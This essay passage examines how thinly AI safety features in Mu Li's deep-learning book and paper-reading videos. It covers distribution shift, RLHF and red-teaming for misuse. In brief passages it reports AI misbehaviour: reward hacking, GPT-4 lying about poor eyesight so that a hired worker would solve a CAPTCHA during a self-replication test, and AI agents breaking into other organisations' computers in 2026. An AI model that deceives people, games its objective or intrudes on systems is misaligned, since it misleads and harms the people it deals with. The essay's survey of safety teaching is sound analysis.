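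The section is about a page long and has no code, which is unusual in a book built around running code. None of the four exercises after it involves measuring unfairness. The closest is a question about how users and advertisers might react when a search engine changes its behaviour.

The preceding pages on distribution shift, where a model is used on data unlike its training data, are much more practical. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The start-up took its healthy samples from university students, so a classifier could tell healthy samples from diseased ones by age or hormone levels without learning anything about the disease. The book also gives a correction for milder cases. If a type of patient makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the patients a clinic will see, each example of that type should count three times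 as much. Readers learn to estimate these weights and then build the correction as an exercise.

The book's material on distribution shift is safety work, although the book doesn't call it that. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists distribution shift as one of five research problems. Another is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal without doing what its designers wanted. The book has a similar example, in which a lender's model finds that people in Oxford shoes repay their loans and people in trainers don't. Before long every applicant wears Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. A student could get from there to the control problem in a few steps, but the book doesn't make the connection.

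According to D2L, Li's practical machine-learning course at Stanford included fairness and model explainability (ways to find out why a model made a prediction). The description of his 2021 Chinese course mentions neither topic, but it is short, and the lectures may have touched on both.

### Five videos out of fifty-nine

The videos are harder to judge because their titles do not show how long the lecturer spent on each topic. Going by titles, five of the 59 entries in Li's catalogue cover a paper or report with substantial material on safety.

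| Video | Date | Minutes | Safety material in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2022 | 24 March 2022 | 80 | one of five chapters is on AI ethics |
| InstructGPT | 29 December 2022 | 67 | tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias |
| HELM | 20 January 2023 | 84 | measures of fairness, bias and toxicity |
| "Anthropic LLM" | 10 March 2023 | 62 | training a model to be harmless |
| GPT-4 | 30 March 2023 | 81 | risks, and attempts to reduce them |

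The AI Index is Stanford's yearly survey of the field, and HELM is a Stanford project that compares language models on many measures. The five videos total about six and a quarter hours, or 12% of the series. The time spent on safety must be well below that, since all five sources are mostly about other topics.

Some of the remaining 54 videos probably touch on safety and risk. The GPT-3 paper has a section on misuse and bias, the CLIP paper discusses surveillance, and the paper on Codex, OpenAI's programming model, analyzes hazards. A lecturer going paragraph by paragraph would reach these sections, but they come late in the papers, where he might skim.

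Safety was becoming a larger part of the series just before the sixteen-month gap. Four of the five videos are among the last six before that break. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, and the series began covering the papers behind it, which happened to discuss harm at length.

### What the channel's viewers learn about RLHF

Two of the five papers are about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. A viewer could see RLHF as a safety method or as a way to make a chatbot useful.

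A CSDN blogger's notes, *论文精读--InstructGPT*, describe OpenAI's version. People first write good answers to a set of prompts, such as a request to explain something to a six-year-old, and engineers fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples. Writing answers is expensive, so people then only rank the model's answers. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

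The reward model turns two scores into a probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that people choose A is about 73%. Training widens the gap when the people ranking the answers chose A, and narrows or reverses it when they chose B. Nothing in the formula refers to safety. If someone asks how to open a locked car, a person ranking for usefulness would put clear instructions first, while one worried about theft might put a refusal first, so the same procedure would train two quite different assistants.

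OpenAI and Anthropic both presented RLHF as a way to make models safer and more useful. OpenAI said it used the method to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", where "aligned" means doing what users intend, but it told the people ranking training answers to put helpfulness first. The results were correspondingly mixed. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 and slightly less toxic, but hardly less biased. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that this training improved scores on almost all language tests and was compatible with specialised skills such as programming.

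The catalogue lists that paper only as "Anthropic LLM", without "helpful" or "harmless". The omission may not be significant, because the catalogue usually labels a video with the model's name, and Anthropic did not launch Claude until four days after this video.

Viewers' notes give only faint hints of how the videos handled the point. The CSDN blogger opens with two problems that InstructGPT was meant to solve. Models fail where data is missing, and they output things they shouldn't, which the blogger calls a safety problem (安全性问题). The post's title uses the Chinese name of Li's series, but the blogger credits neither Li nor the channel. *ChatGPT Papers* (2023), a set of reading notes on the document site Feishu, quotes Li, as "Mu the god", on a different paper. He found DeepMind's AlphaCode paper less sincere and more self-congratulatory than the Codex one. The notes' entry on InstructGPT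 starts with the small labelled dataset and the ranking, and treats RLHF as a technique. Of the two sources, only the Feishu notes can be linked to Li.

Nor is it certain whose presentation they would be reporting, since Yi Zhu may have given some of the five videos.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse comes up mainly in the GPT-4 video, which the catalogue links to OpenAI's announcement. In the announcement's section on risks, OpenAI says more than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity and biological threats, tried to get dangerous answers from the model. It also says GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for prohibited content. A viewer who heard that section would learn that people might use a language model to do harm, and that its developer can reduce this risk without eliminating it.

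None of the 59 videos is devoted to loss of control. The nearest material is in GPT-4's system card, which OpenAI published with the model two weeks before the GPT-4 video appeared. The card describes a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The model failed, though during the testing it persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have poor eyesight. The presenter could have discussed the card, but the catalogue links only to the announcement of the model.

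Li's five-part reading of Meta's Llama 3.1 paper was another chance to discuss safety. The five parts cover the introduction, the pretraining data, the model, the computing infrastructure and the training process. They stop before the paper explains how Meta taught the model to follow instructions, and before the safety section, which comes later among the results. The copy of the catalogue from about March 2025, six months after the fifth part, lists no sixth.

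The series therefore seems never to have reached the safety section. It also omitted the chapters on instruction-following, running the model efficiently, images and speech, some of which are close to Li's own business. Li would have had little reason to skip those chapters just to avoid safety, so it is more likely that the readings stopped early. Viewers of the second part may still have learned about one safety measure, because the material for that part includes Meta's description of how it filtered out websites likely to contain unsafe content or personal information.

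### How much the gap matters

No direct statement from Li about AI risk has turned up, though one would be better evidence of his views than a count of his videos. This is weak evidence that he has never made one, because a text search would miss the many hours of speech he has recorded. In 2024 he reportedly said that language models are far from general intelligence, but that remark was about their abilities and doesn't show that he thinks they are harmless. His company, Boson, sells AI models, which might be a reason to play down their dangers, but his teaching already covered risk only thinly in 2021, before work at Boson began, according to its co-founder.

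The following criticism is therefore an inference from the catalogue, not a report of what critics have said. Li calls the influential papers on his list must-reads, so a student with no other guide could reasonably conclude that a subject missing from it is minor or unscientific. The latest entry is also from September 2024, so the list does not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

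One good reply to this criticism is that Li set out to teach influential deep-learning papers and has no duty to cover everything. Even object detection, a far more established subject, gets only one paper reading. The reply that the papers predate the debate is less convincing, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out five years before the series began and falls within Li's ten-year window. Teaching technique doesn't rule out teaching safety either, since the Anthropic paper covers both extensively. A lecture on reward hacking would have suited his audience, as it needs little more than the idea of a loss function and an example of a model that exploits it.

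Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) of National Taiwan University, whose Mandarin lectures are also popular online, shows that AI safety can be taught to beginners. His 2021 machine-learning course included lectures on explainability and on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a model. His spring 2024 introduction to generative AI included two lectures on the safety of large language models, one on their mistakes and biases and one on how people trick them. Lee was planning a university course, and gaps are easier to notice in a syllabus than in a series of papers chosen one at a time. His two safety lectures are mostly about bias, harmful output and misuse, so a student who watched them along with Li's videos would still know little about how people might lose control of an AI system.
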